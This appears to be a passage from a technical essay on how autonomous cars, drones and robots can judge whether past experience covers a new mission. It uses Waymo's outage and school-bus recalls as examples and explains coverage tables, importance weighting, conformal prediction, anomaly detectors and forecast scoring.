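The San Francisco power cut had a similar effect. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The fleet therefore had experience with dark signals, and it crossed more than 7,000 that day.

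Too many simultaneous requests overwhelmed the system. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars had no notable problems in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer. The company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

Experience of small outages would not have revealed the problem, as a simple queue shows. If the remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute, cars rarely wait long when 15 arrive each minute. At 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute, so after ten minutes a new request has 100 others ahead of it and waits five minutes. Logs from outages that never exceeded 20 requests a minute would show only short delays.

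Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that not all of these stops involved dark signals and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. That percentage does not show how long the stops lasted. According to SFMTA, an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Emergency dispatchers also spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, most of it on hold.

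Waymo now has an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about traffic lights that have lost power, which is the right sign to monitor. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. These changes deal with a power cut like the last one, but a different disaster could disable them too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which driverless cars need to reach their remote helpers.

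Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans, test them in exercises with the city and update them as their fleets grow. Fleet size matters because twice as many cars would send roughly twice as many requests in the same outage. Past outages can provide little of the proof Koopman wants. All 829 cars experienced the same event, so they count as a single trial when estimating how the fleet would cope with another citywide blackout.

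Shared software can also make failures cluster. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes cars in Phoenix that drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. These 13 incidents happened on three days, so they are closer to three independent failures than 13.

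After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognized and responded to closures. That did not prevent the Bay Area incidents, in which some cars may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June. Engineers can group failures by date, place and software version to find a shared cause, but the next group of failures may have a different cause.

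### A changed machine

A software release can make past missions misleading for one situation while leaving them useful for most others. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

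Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident happened on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by July and was adding about two million each week. The fleet had therefore driven only about two million miles with the faulty release in wide use before that incident. NHTSA inferred from the total mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before. But if Waymo's explanation is right, miles driven before the August release are poor evidence about this fault.

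Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. Comparing rates between software versions in this way can reveal a fault that the overall success rate hides. Engineers can also run a new version on recordings of past encounters before releasing it. That might have exposed this fault, but a recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had behaved differently.

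Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and recalled the software in December. In a letter of 5 November, it told the Austin school district that updates were in place, but the district complained of five violations after that date. Some of the cars involved may not have received the fix yet, but that can't explain the violations in January 2026.

One of the January incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes a car that stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. If engineers counted only violations, this incident would look like another failure of the software fix. They can distinguish the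 worker's error from a software failure only if the log includes the question and the answer.

In early December, the district also tried to help Waymo collect the missing experience by providing seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Its transport director said there were two or three more violations after the test. A session like this can supply examples of different lights and stop arms, but it can't reproduce a busy road or a remote worker's mistake.

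Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate, and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing it. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

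Wear and damage can make old logs misleading in the same way, as they did for the simulated robot with the damaged wheels.

### An opponent who adapts

Opponents, unlike wind, will repeat whatever works against a drone. In 2026, as Ukraine increased its AI-assisted drone strikes on Russian supply vehicles, Russian forces began painting zebra stripes on some of their vehicles. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin explains in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) that the painted vehicles no longer resemble the images used to train the drones' recognition software.

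A person can easily recognize a Russian vehicle despite its painted stripes, but Humphreys told RFE/RL that the software would need retraining on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern. Recent photographs already show a truck with black-and-white swirls instead of stripes. Frames from before the stripes appeared, stored on Ukraine's platform for training battlefield AI, would be of little help in recognizing striped vehicles.

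The evidence that the paint works is mostly expert opinion, and some analysts doubt that it does. UNITED24 Media cites a report that the paint would not affect thermal cameras, which more and more drones carry. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL only that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting.

An opponent's changes are especially damaging to an estimate because they move the mix of conditions towards the system's weaknesses. Suppose a drone's software recognizes 95% of plain trucks but 40% of striped ones. If a fifth of the trucks are striped, it recognizes 84% overall. An opponent who notices that striped trucks survive more often will paint stripes on the rest, and the rate will fall to 40%.

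Operators can look for a drop in recent success, or for images of vehicles that a person recognizes but the software does not. They can then retrain the software and give recent missions more weight. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that recognition models need continuous real-world data as opponents improve their evasion. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War described drones that still depended on people to adapt and train their models for new environments.

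Relying only on recent missions makes the sample smaller. If only the last 20 missions reflect the current camouflage, even 19 successes are compatible with a true success rate of 75%. The opponent may change the camouflage again before the operator has records of 200 such missions.

### A condition that nobody logged

All ten of the drone's strong-wind logs include the wind speed, but suppose none records whether there were buildings upwind of the mast. The drone succeeded on all five flights over open ground but on only one of five near buildings, where the air was turbulent. The overall success rate of 60% is far too low for open ground and far too high near buildings. If the next ten missions are all in a city centre, the operator should expect about two successes.

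When missions with nearly identical logs have very different outcomes, engineers should suspect that the logs are missing a condition that affected the outcome, particularly if the failures cluster at certain sites. They may be able to recover it afterwards. For example, if the logs include the drone's position, they can look up the nearby buildings on a map. A map won't show other conditions, such as a screw that a technician left loose before the flight.

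Searching old logs for an explanation can also produce a false one. If buildings made no difference, a split this uneven would still occur about 5% of the time. Engineers who check 20 unrelated conditions should expect about one to look equally convincing by chance, so they need to test the explanation on new flights.

The San Francisco power cut also involved a missing condition. Each car could detect the dark signal in front of it, but a single broken traffic light and a citywide blackout can look the same from one intersection. Waymo's planned improvements included giving the cars more information about regional outages.

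### How well large, varied records generalize

Waymo's overall safety record is the best evidence against taking these warnings too far. The company told CBS News that its cars have one-twelfth as many pedestrian injury crashes as human drivers. Its cars also have much lower injury crash rates than human drivers in each of several cities with different streets and weather. Such consistent results would be unlikely if experience from one city were useless in the next.

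A car uses many of the same abilities to avoid a pedestrian in Phoenix and in Austin, so practice in one city should help in the other. Those abilities may keep working even when the car breaks a specific rule. Waymo's recall report on cars that passed stopped school buses lists no collisions from the fault, and says that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions still worked fully during those passes. The margin was sometimes small, though. A letter from the Austin school district, which NHTSA published, describes a car that passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

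The variety of past missions matters more than their number. If outcomes at the same site have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for grouped flights shows that 200 flights at one site carry about as much information as ten independent flights. Fifty flights spread evenly over ten sites carry about as much as 36 independent flights. The inspection drone's operator could therefore learn more from the smaller record, provided the ten sites resemble the places where the drone will work next.

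Even a varied record is a poor guide to performance in one uncommon situation. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman quotes Waymo's reply to an Austin television station that had asked about the latest bus violation. The company cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries and its efforts to improve around school buses. Like the drone's 97%, the injury rate may be correct and still not show how well the cars handle school buses.

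The overall figures would barely change even if the cars often failed at school buses. Waymo linked 12 citations to the original fault, all within about seven weeks. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The recall report does not include the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered, which engineers would need to calculate a success rate.

A large fleet will also keep encountering rare conditions for the first time. Suppose there are 100 kinds of rare event, and a fleet encounters each kind once every 200 million miles on average. After 200 million miles, the fleet would not have encountered about 37 of them, and it would encounter about two of those in the next ten million miles. Waymo's flood recall covers software going back to March 2022, but the only event in the recall report happened in April 2026, when the fleet had driven more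 than 220 million miles.

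## Detecting a mission that past experience does not cover

Before the inspection drone takes off, its software can check whether the logs contain missions like the next one. The simplest check is a table that counts past flights in each combination of conditions. Suppose the 200 flights divide up like this:

| | Day, dry | Day, rain | Night, dry | Night, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light wind | 150 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
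| Strong wind | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The drone has flown 10 times in strong wind and 15 times at night, but never in strong wind at night. Software that checked each condition separately would wrongly treat a windy night mission as familiar.

Someone has to set the boundaries between cells. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), safety standards require good coverage but leave these boundaries to the standards of each industry or to expert judgement. The choice of boundaries can hide a gap in past experience. If "strong" wind means above 8 m/s and all ten flights took place below 11 m/s, a mission in 16 m/s wind falls into a cell that looks occupied.

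Tables also grow quickly as conditions are added. *SCALOFT* (Proma et al., 2025) listed the conditions that a drone might meet in an underground mine, including dust, airflow, methane and wall material, and found thousands of combinations, often too many even to simulate. Ten conditions at three levels each give 59,049 cells, and 200 flights can fill at most 0.3% of them. Engineers can instead check every pair of conditions, which leaves only 405 combinations, but they would then miss dangers that arise only when three conditions coincide, such as strong wind, rain and a worn battery.

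*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes a check that follows guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Engineers compare the spread of each condition in their data with the spread expected in operation before looking for missing combinations of conditions. The order matters because adding data to correct the spread also changes which combinations are present.

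Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, turn the counts into a score:

coverage = min(*n*, *c*) / *n*,

where *c* is the number of matching records and *n* is the number that engineers consider sufficient. If *n* is 20, the inspection drone's coverage is 1 for light wind on a dry day, 0.4 for strong wind on a dry day and 0 for strong wind at night.

Researchers tested the idea on software that predicts paths for a self-driving car. They scored each scene by how often its combination of nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection with a vehicle ahead, occurred in the software's training data from Singapore. They lowered the scores of complicated scenes, which presumably take more practice, and compared the scores with the software's errors in Boston. The correlation was only about −0.1, so the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in errors. In one low-scoring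 scene, the software correctly predicted that the car would stay stopped behind another vehicle.

Braat and colleagues suggest that their nine patterns left out features that affect performance. The counts may also overstate experience because the scenes were half a second apart, so two thousand matching scenes could come from 17 minutes of driving.

### Asking a person when a place is new

A table that divides wind speeds at 8 m/s treats 7.9 and 8.1 m/s as different but 8.1 and 20 m/s as the same. Measuring the distance between the new situation and the nearest past one avoids such boundaries. *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) bases a robot's self-assessment on this distance. The robot judges its competence only if it has been in a similar situation before, a check that assumption-alignment tracking lacks.

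A small neural network converts each camera image into a list of numbers, and the software finds the closest list from an environment the robot already knows. The probability that the current environment is known is

*P*(known) = exp(−*D*² / *S*²),

where *D* is the distance to that closest match. The constant *S* determines how quickly the probability falls. The researchers set it using a large public collection of photographs of places, so that a typical photograph and its nearest neighbour, such as a park and a forest, would score 0.5. If the typical distance is 10, *S* is about 12. An environment at a distance of 5 then scores 0.84, and one at a distance of 20 scores 0.06.

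If *P*(known) is above a chosen threshold, the robot reuses a person's verdict on whether it was competent in the nearest environment. A score of 0.84 becomes +0.84 if the verdict was yes and −0.84 if it was no. If *P*(known) is below the threshold, the robot asks a person whether it is competent and stores the answer.

The demonstration used images from a robot driving through an office building, with the task of finding people. The robot started with no prior knowledge, so it asked a person, who confirmed that it could detect people in the corridor. It applied that answer to other corridors without asking again. When it entered a laboratory, it recognized that the room was new and asked for help. The person answered that the robot was not competent there, because desks and chairs hid people and many people were sitting. On a second trip along the same route, the robot judged its competence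 correctly in both places without help.

This shows that the procedure works on one route, but the second trip tested the robot's memory more than its judgement, because it had already received the answers. Burghouts and colleagues reported no error rates. They also did not check whether environments that score 0.84 are familiar 84% of the time, so *P*(known) is better understood as a similarity score than as a probability.

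The inspection drone could not use camera images alone, because a mast looks much the same in light and strong wind. Engineers would have to add wind speed to the list of numbers and decide how large a difference in wind speed counts as much as a given difference between images.

Burghouts and colleagues also describe a version for robots whose limits people already know. An engineer writes a statement such as "not competent in nature", and the software combines visual similarity with similarity of meaning. A park looks somewhat like a forest, and "forest" is close in meaning to "nature", so the software estimates about a 50% chance that the robot is incompetent in the park. Such statements are useful for empty cells, where the robot has no verdict of its own to reuse.

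### How many relevant flights the logs contain

Coverage also matters for a whole batch of missions. When the inspection drone moves to the coast, where half the flights are in strong wind, its operator can reweight the old flights to match. This method, importance weighting, gives each logged flight the weight

*w* = share of its condition in the new missions / share of its condition in the logs.

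*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) explains why this works. The earlier estimate for the coast multiplied the success rate in each condition by that condition's new share. Multiplying by the old share and then by *w* gives the same result. The logs already contain each condition in its old share, so only the multiplication by *w* remains. Both methods assume that only the mix of conditions has changed.

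| | Light wind | Strong wind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of logged flights | 95% | 5% |
| Share of coastal flights | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each flight | 0.50 / 0.95 = 0.526 | 0.50 / 0.05 = 10 |
| Sum of weights | 190 × 0.526 = 100 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Sum of squared weights | 190 × 0.526² = 52.6 | 10 × 10² = 1,000 |

The weighted success rate is again 79%. To find out how much evidence supports it, engineers can calculate the effective sample size:

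(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 200² / 1,052.6 = 38.

The 200 flights therefore carry about as much information about the coast as 38 flights there would. If a quarter of the new missions were in strong wind, the figure would be 109. If all of them were, it would be 10, because the light-wind flights would have no weight.

Even 38 is too high here. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for weighting surveys, explains that the usual formula, from the statistician Leslie Kish, assumes that weights and outcomes are unrelated. But the drone's heavily weighted flights are also the ones that often fail. Those ten flights account for nearly all the uncertainty, and the estimate of 79% is only about as precise as one from 27 coastal flights.

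Flights made close together in time or space reduce the figure further. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov, 2026) adjusts reweighted estimates for this dependence. On three sets of real monitoring data, its confidence intervals contained the true value more often than intervals that treated each record as independent. If the drone flew its ten strong-wind missions on two afternoons, and those ten provide little more information than three independent missions would, the 200 flights provide about as much information as nine coastal flights.

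Weighting fails completely for conditions that have no logged flights. Suppose half of the coastal missions are in light wind and half are in storms, which the drone has never flown in. The weight of a storm flight would be 0.5 divided by zero, but the logs contain no storm flight to weight. Software that applies the formula to the logged flights will therefore use only the 190 light-wind flights, report a success rate of 98.9% and calculate an effective sample size of 190. This result looks better than the one for strong wind because no storm flights enter the calculation. Engineers can catch the error by checking that the weights average 1 before the software rescales them. Here they average 0.5, because half of the new missions have no counterpart in the logs.

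Engineers often have to estimate the weights, and bad estimates can also produce a reassuringly large effective sample size. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) shows this in simulated medical trials. As the patients in the trial became less like the target population, the effective sample size of well-chosen weights fell from 828 to 134. With weights from a model that did not account for much of the difference, it fell only from 899 to 644, but the resulting estimates had four to seven times as much bias.

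Comparing more conditions makes such mistakes less likely but leaves fewer relevant flights. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that, in a large enough sample, adding a condition never increases the effective sample size and may reduce it. They recommend selecting the relevant features before weighting. For the drone, the comparison should probably include wind and daylight but not the day of the week. Adding daylight would show that the logs contain no windy night flights to reweight.

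### Conformal prediction

An operator considering one mission may want to know how far its result could differ from the prediction. Conformal prediction answers this from past errors, without assuming that they follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the common "split" version, which would work as follows for the drone's flight time:

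1. Engineers build a predictor of flight time from one set of logs.
2. They apply it to *n* other flights, called the calibration set, and record how many minutes each prediction was off.
3. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and select the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the share of misses they can accept.
4. For the next flight, the software reports the predicted time plus or minus the selected error.

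With 99 calibration flights and *α* at 10%, the engineers select the 90th smallest error. If that error is 2.5 minutes and the software predicts a 16-minute flight, the range is 13.5 to 18.5 minutes, within the 20-minute limit.

The range has at least a 90% chance of containing the actual time if the flights are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 99 old flights and the new one is equally likely. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the proof. The new flight's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the predictor is bad, but the ranges will then be wide.

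Engineers can use the same procedure to set an alarm for unfamiliar missions. They replace the prediction error with a measure of how unfamiliar a mission is, such as its distance to the nearest logged mission, and raise the alarm when a new mission's value exceeds the 90th smallest. At most 10% of ordinary missions will then set off the alarm. The procedure does not guarantee what share of unfamiliar missions the alarm will catch.

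A small calibration set limits the confidence level at which the method can give a finite range. With only the ten strong-wind flights, a 90% range uses the largest of the ten errors. A 95% range would use the 11th smallest error, but there are only ten, so the range is unlimited. A finite 95% range needs at least 19 flights.

Pooling all the flights gives a finite range, but the guarantee then holds only on average across conditions. Suppose the error exceeds 2.5 minutes on 8% of light-wind flights and 48% of strong-wind flights. The range misses the intended 10% of the time with the old mix of winds, but 28% of the time at the coast. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the general problem that ranges contain the true value too rarely when the new mix includes more of a harder condition.

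Correia and Louizos (2025) point out in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that exchangeability is hard to verify. They show how to use new data without known outcomes to estimate how much reliability is lost when exchangeability fails. An operator could apply that idea to the wind forecasts for the coast before the drone flies there.

Other extensions try to restore the guarantee. A 2019 method by Tibshirani and colleagues weights the calibration errors the same way as the flights in the table above. It also gives the new mission a weight, which it attaches to an infinitely large error. A mission of a kind that is rare in the logs gets a large weight, so its range becomes very wide or unlimited. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proves that the average squared weight determines whether reliability improves at the usual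 rate as the calibration set grows. For the coastal mix this average is 5.3, and dividing 200 flights by it gives the 38 calculated earlier.

Because the weights are usually estimates, *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) allows for errors in them. In the paper's experiments, the predicted ranges widened with stronger shifts and narrowed with more data.

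Robust conformal prediction widens the range enough to cover any shift up to a chosen size, without using weights. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that nobody can know that size without some prior knowledge. They therefore measure a condition that reflects the change, such as traffic density, and use a generative model to produce artificial prediction errors for its current value. The software calibrates on these errors and adds a margin for the generative model's inaccuracy.

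The test used a simulated vehicle avoiding two moving obstacles in ten environments that differed increasingly from the original one. The measured condition was the obstacles' sideways speed. With fixed calibration data, the vehicle often collided when it planned its whole path at the start, and less often when it kept replanning. With the robust ranges, it was almost always safe and met the 90% target in all ten environments. The generative model had learned from five of these environments, and most of the others lay between those five. The result therefore supports using the method between known conditions, such as in a 12 m/s wind after flights at 10 and 14 m/s, but is much weaker evidence for using it in a 25 m/s storm.

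Adaptive methods widen the predicted range after an outcome falls outside it and narrow it after an outcome falls inside. Rahaman and colleagues object that these methods are reliable only on average over time. A drone in its first storm could crash before the range had widened enough.

### Detectors that learn what is normal

A camera image or a set of motor readings contains too many numbers to check against a table or a simple list of conditions. For such input, learned detectors are trained on data from normal runs and raise an alarm when new input differs from that data. Many of them need no recorded failures, unlike detectors that use examples of success and failure to predict whether a learned policy will fail.

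Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored a two-armed robot that a remote technician uses to plug in cables in a data centre (*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*). They trained a world model on normal runs to predict the next camera images and joint positions, along with its own uncertainty. The uncertainty is low for movements like those in training and higher for unusual ones. They used conformal prediction to set the level of uncertainty that triggers an alarm.

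In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on simulated movements of a humanoid robot and adjusted its thresholds with three one-minute runs on the real robot. The detector checks 50 times a second whether any single reading, or the average of all of them, is far less probable than in normal operation. Checking single readings improved detection in their simulations because many faults affect only a few joints or sensors, and an average dilutes them.

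An alarm alone doesn't show an operator what to do next. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) therefore trained two models for a four-legged robot that reads gauges. One model was trained on successful readings and the other on known kinds of failure, such as a pipe blocking the view. If an image fits only the success model, the robot waits for a command to go to the next gauge. If it fits only the failure model, the robot records the gauge and returns later. An image that fits neither is unfamiliar, and if it is blurry, the robot zooms in and tries again.

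| Detector | Abnormal or unfamiliar runs in the test | Share detected | Normal runs in the test | Share misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues, cable robot | 9 | 95% | 7 | 12% |
| Munn and colleagues, humanoid | 63 | 89% | 15 | 7% |
| Ho and colleagues, gauge reader | 53 | 91% | 45 | 9% |

The humanoid results are impressive, since the best older detector caught only 18 of the 63 abnormal runs in the same data. But the researchers staged the abnormal runs, using pushes, extra loads, delays and similar disturbances. One false alarm in 15 normal runs is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 32%. Ward and colleagues averaged their results over repeated splits of a very small set of runs, and the share of normal runs that their method classified correctly varied widely between splits.

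Results also depend heavily on the threshold. When Ho and colleagues set it so that 90%, 95% or 100% of the calibration videos fell below it, the system detected 91%, 77% and none of the unfamiliar videos, respectively. They chose the 90% setting after comparing the test results, so it may do somewhat worse on new videos.

If the inspection drone had a detector as good as the humanoid's and 10 of its next 200 missions were unfamiliar, the detector would catch about nine of them and raise about 13 false alarms. An operator could check all 22 flagged missions by hand, but most of the alarms would probably be false.

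### What an alarm leaves open

Unfamiliar conditions may be harmless. Ward and colleagues warn that a different background colour could trigger their detector. Its uncertainty also rose when the robot broke off an attempt to grab a cable, because aborted attempts were rare in training, even though they were not failures. A freshly painted mast might have the same effect on the inspection drone. If the operator cancelled every mission that set off an alarm, the drone would do less useful work and gain no experience with the new paint.

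Familiar conditions may also be dangerous. After enough flights in strong wind, the drone's software would rightly treat strong wind as familiar, but the drone might still fail on 40% of those missions. Coverage shows how much evidence supports the estimated chance of success, which can still be low. The input can also look normal when something is wrong. Ward and colleagues cite earlier findings that some models trained to recognize normal images assign high probability to abnormal ones, partly because they respond more to fine pixel patterns than to what the picture shows.

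All of these methods depend on what the system measures. If the logs omit the buildings upwind of a mast, a flight into turbulent air beside a tower counts as another strong-wind flight in the table. Its weight, its distance from past flights and its conformal range will all be wrong in the same way. If an ice-covered wind sensor reads 2 m/s during a storm, the flight would fall in the cell with the most past flights. A detector that monitors motor load and drift might register the turbulence or the storm, but only after takeoff.

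Before take-off, the software should report the evidence along with any alarm. For a windy night mission, it could report that the drone has flown 10 times in strong wind and 15 times at night, but never in strong wind at night, and that the logs alone give no success rate for the combination. It should also list the conditions it compared, so that an operator who sees a tower beside the mast knows the software has not considered it.

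## Testing the self-assessment and keeping it current

Engineers have to test a drone's forecasts of its own success rate separately from its flying. A drone that completes 97% of its strong-wind flights can wrongly forecast 60%, and its operator will then cancel missions unnecessarily. A mediocre drone can also forecast its own 60% success rate accurately.

DARPA asked the contractors in its competency programme to specify measures for four criteria, which Israelsen and colleagues list.

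| Criterion | Question | Example for the inspection drone |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the assessment include everything that affects success? | It includes wind, but not buildings upwind of the mast |
| Correctness | Is the effect of each influence known? | Engineers know how much strong wind lowers the success rate |
| Fidelity | Are the predicted levels of competency accurate? | Flights rated 60% succeed about 60% of the time |
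| Reliability | Does the machine keep to its stated level? | It still completes 60% of such flights next month |

DARPA's *coverage* refers to the list of influences, not the range of conditions in past missions. A drone with logs from every wind speed could still fail DARPA's criterion because nobody recorded the buildings.

In *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, Planer and Sierchio (2022) applied the criteria to a neural network that estimates distances to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. They reported over 95% for coverage and 90% for correctness. Fidelity was 80% when the software used a short summary of the conditions and 99% when it used all the detail it had learned. For reliability, they gave only an example requirement, that the car should detect 99% of obstacles in time when it is sunny. Their correctness score measured how often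 the software predicted which internal strategy the network would use, which is narrower than knowing the effect of every influence. Contractors could define their own measures, so a 90% score may mean different things in different projects.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of fidelity is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²,

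where *p* is the forecast probability of success and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. For the ten strong-wind flights, two constant forecasts compare as follows.

| Forecast for each flight | Six successes | Four failures | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 6 × 0.03² = 0.005 | 4 × 0.97² = 3.764 | 0.38 |
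| 60% | 6 × 0.40² = 0.960 | 4 × 0.60² = 1.440 | 0.24 |

The 97% forecast does worse than a coin toss. If the true success rate is *r*, a constant forecast has an expected score of

*r*(1 − *r*) + (*p* − *r*)².

The first part comes from the missions themselves, and the second comes from the error in the forecast. In strong wind, the first part is 0.24, and the second is 0.14 for the 97% forecast.

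The first part makes comparing scores between machines misleading. The drone that completes 97% of its flights but forecasts 60% would score 0.17, which is better than the 0.24 of the well-calibrated but mediocre drone. Engineers should compare estimators only on the same missions.

The 60% forecast also has an unfair advantage because it comes from the same ten flights it is scored on, so no other constant forecast could score better. Forecasting each flight from the other nine instead gives a score of 0.30, still clearly better than 0.38.

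The Brier score adds little extra penalty for extreme confidence. A failure adds 0.94 to the total after a 97% forecast of success and 0.998 after a 99.9% forecast, although the second forecast put the chance of failure 30 times lower. The log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, adds 3.5 and 6.9. Under both rules, a system gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate, so an operator who fears overconfidence can also use the log score.

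If the software revises its forecast during a flight, engineers should separately score the forecasts made at fixed moments, such as take-off and the halfway point. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that averaging a mission's forecasts and then scoring the average can penalize honest forecasts.

### Good ranking with bad probabilities

A calibration curve shows which forecasts are too high or too low. Engineers sort the forecasts into groups, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot each group's average forecast against its actual success rate. For a well-calibrated system, the points lie along the diagonal. Cao and colleagues summarize the curve with one number, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between forecast and success rate, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group.

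Each group needs enough missions to test its forecast. Six successes in ten flights are weak evidence against an 80% forecast but good evidence against a 97% forecast, because a drone with a 97% success rate would have six or fewer successes in only about one in 6,800 sets of ten flights.

The area under the ROC curve measures discrimination. For each cut-off, the curve plots the share of successful missions with forecasts above it against the corresponding share of failed missions. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen successful mission had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half.

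The inspection drone's 194 successes and 6 failures form 1,164 pairs of one success and one failure. If the software forecasts a 98.9% chance of success in light wind and 60% in strong wind, it ranks 752 pairs correctly, ties 400 and ranks 12 incorrectly, so the area is 0.82. The last row of the table gives the result for forecasts of 30% and 10% instead.

| Forecasts for the 200 flights | Brier score | Calibration error | ROC area |
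|---|---|---|---|
| 97% for every flight | 0.029 | 0 points | 0.50 |
| 98.9% in light wind, 60% in strong wind | 0.022 | 0 points | 0.82 |
| 30% in light wind, 10% in strong wind | 0.486 | 68 points | 0.82 |

The last two estimators rank the flights identically, but an operator who believed the second would ground a drone that nearly always succeeds. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that the area stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the forecasts, while the Brier score can change. The Brier score is less informative when one condition dominates. The first two rows of the table differ by only 0.007 because 95% of the flights were in light wind, so engineers should calculate the score separately for strong wind.

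The area of 0.82 comes entirely from the difference between wind conditions. All flights in strong wind have the same forecast, so the area among them is 0.5. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) splits the area for AI agents into the same two parts, between conditions and within a condition, much as Hathidara separated recognizing hard tasks from recognizing failing attempts.

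The area can be calculated only if the test contains both successes and failures. In *EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of early warnings of robot failure, all 56 attempts in the halfway test of one task ended in failure, so the area was undefined. The drone's engineers would have the same problem if its next five strong-wind flights all succeeded.

Acting on forecasts that score well doesn't always help. *Disentangling Task Difficulty* cites a finding by Vasudev and colleagues that software can predict failures well and still lower the success rate, because its interventions disrupt attempts that would have succeeded.

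### Holding back the right missions

The fairest test compares forecasts the software saved before each mission with what happened. A new estimator has no saved forecasts, so engineers build it from some of the old logs and test it on the rest. Which logs they hold back can greatly change the result.

Suppose the drone flew its ten strong-wind missions on two afternoons, succeeding on all five flights on the first and on one of five on the second. Forecasting each flight from the other nine gives the Brier score of 0.30. Forecasting each afternoon's flights from the other afternoon gives 0.72, because the forecast success rate is 100% when based on the first afternoon and 20% when based on the second. The second test is the relevant one for an operator planning a flight on a third afternoon.

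*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends deciding what will be new when the system is in use and then dividing the data accordingly.

| What will be new | What to hold back |
|---|---|
| The site | All flights at one site, then at the next, and so on |
| The season | The most recent season, with only earlier flights in the estimator |
| The aircraft | All flights by one drone, then by the next |

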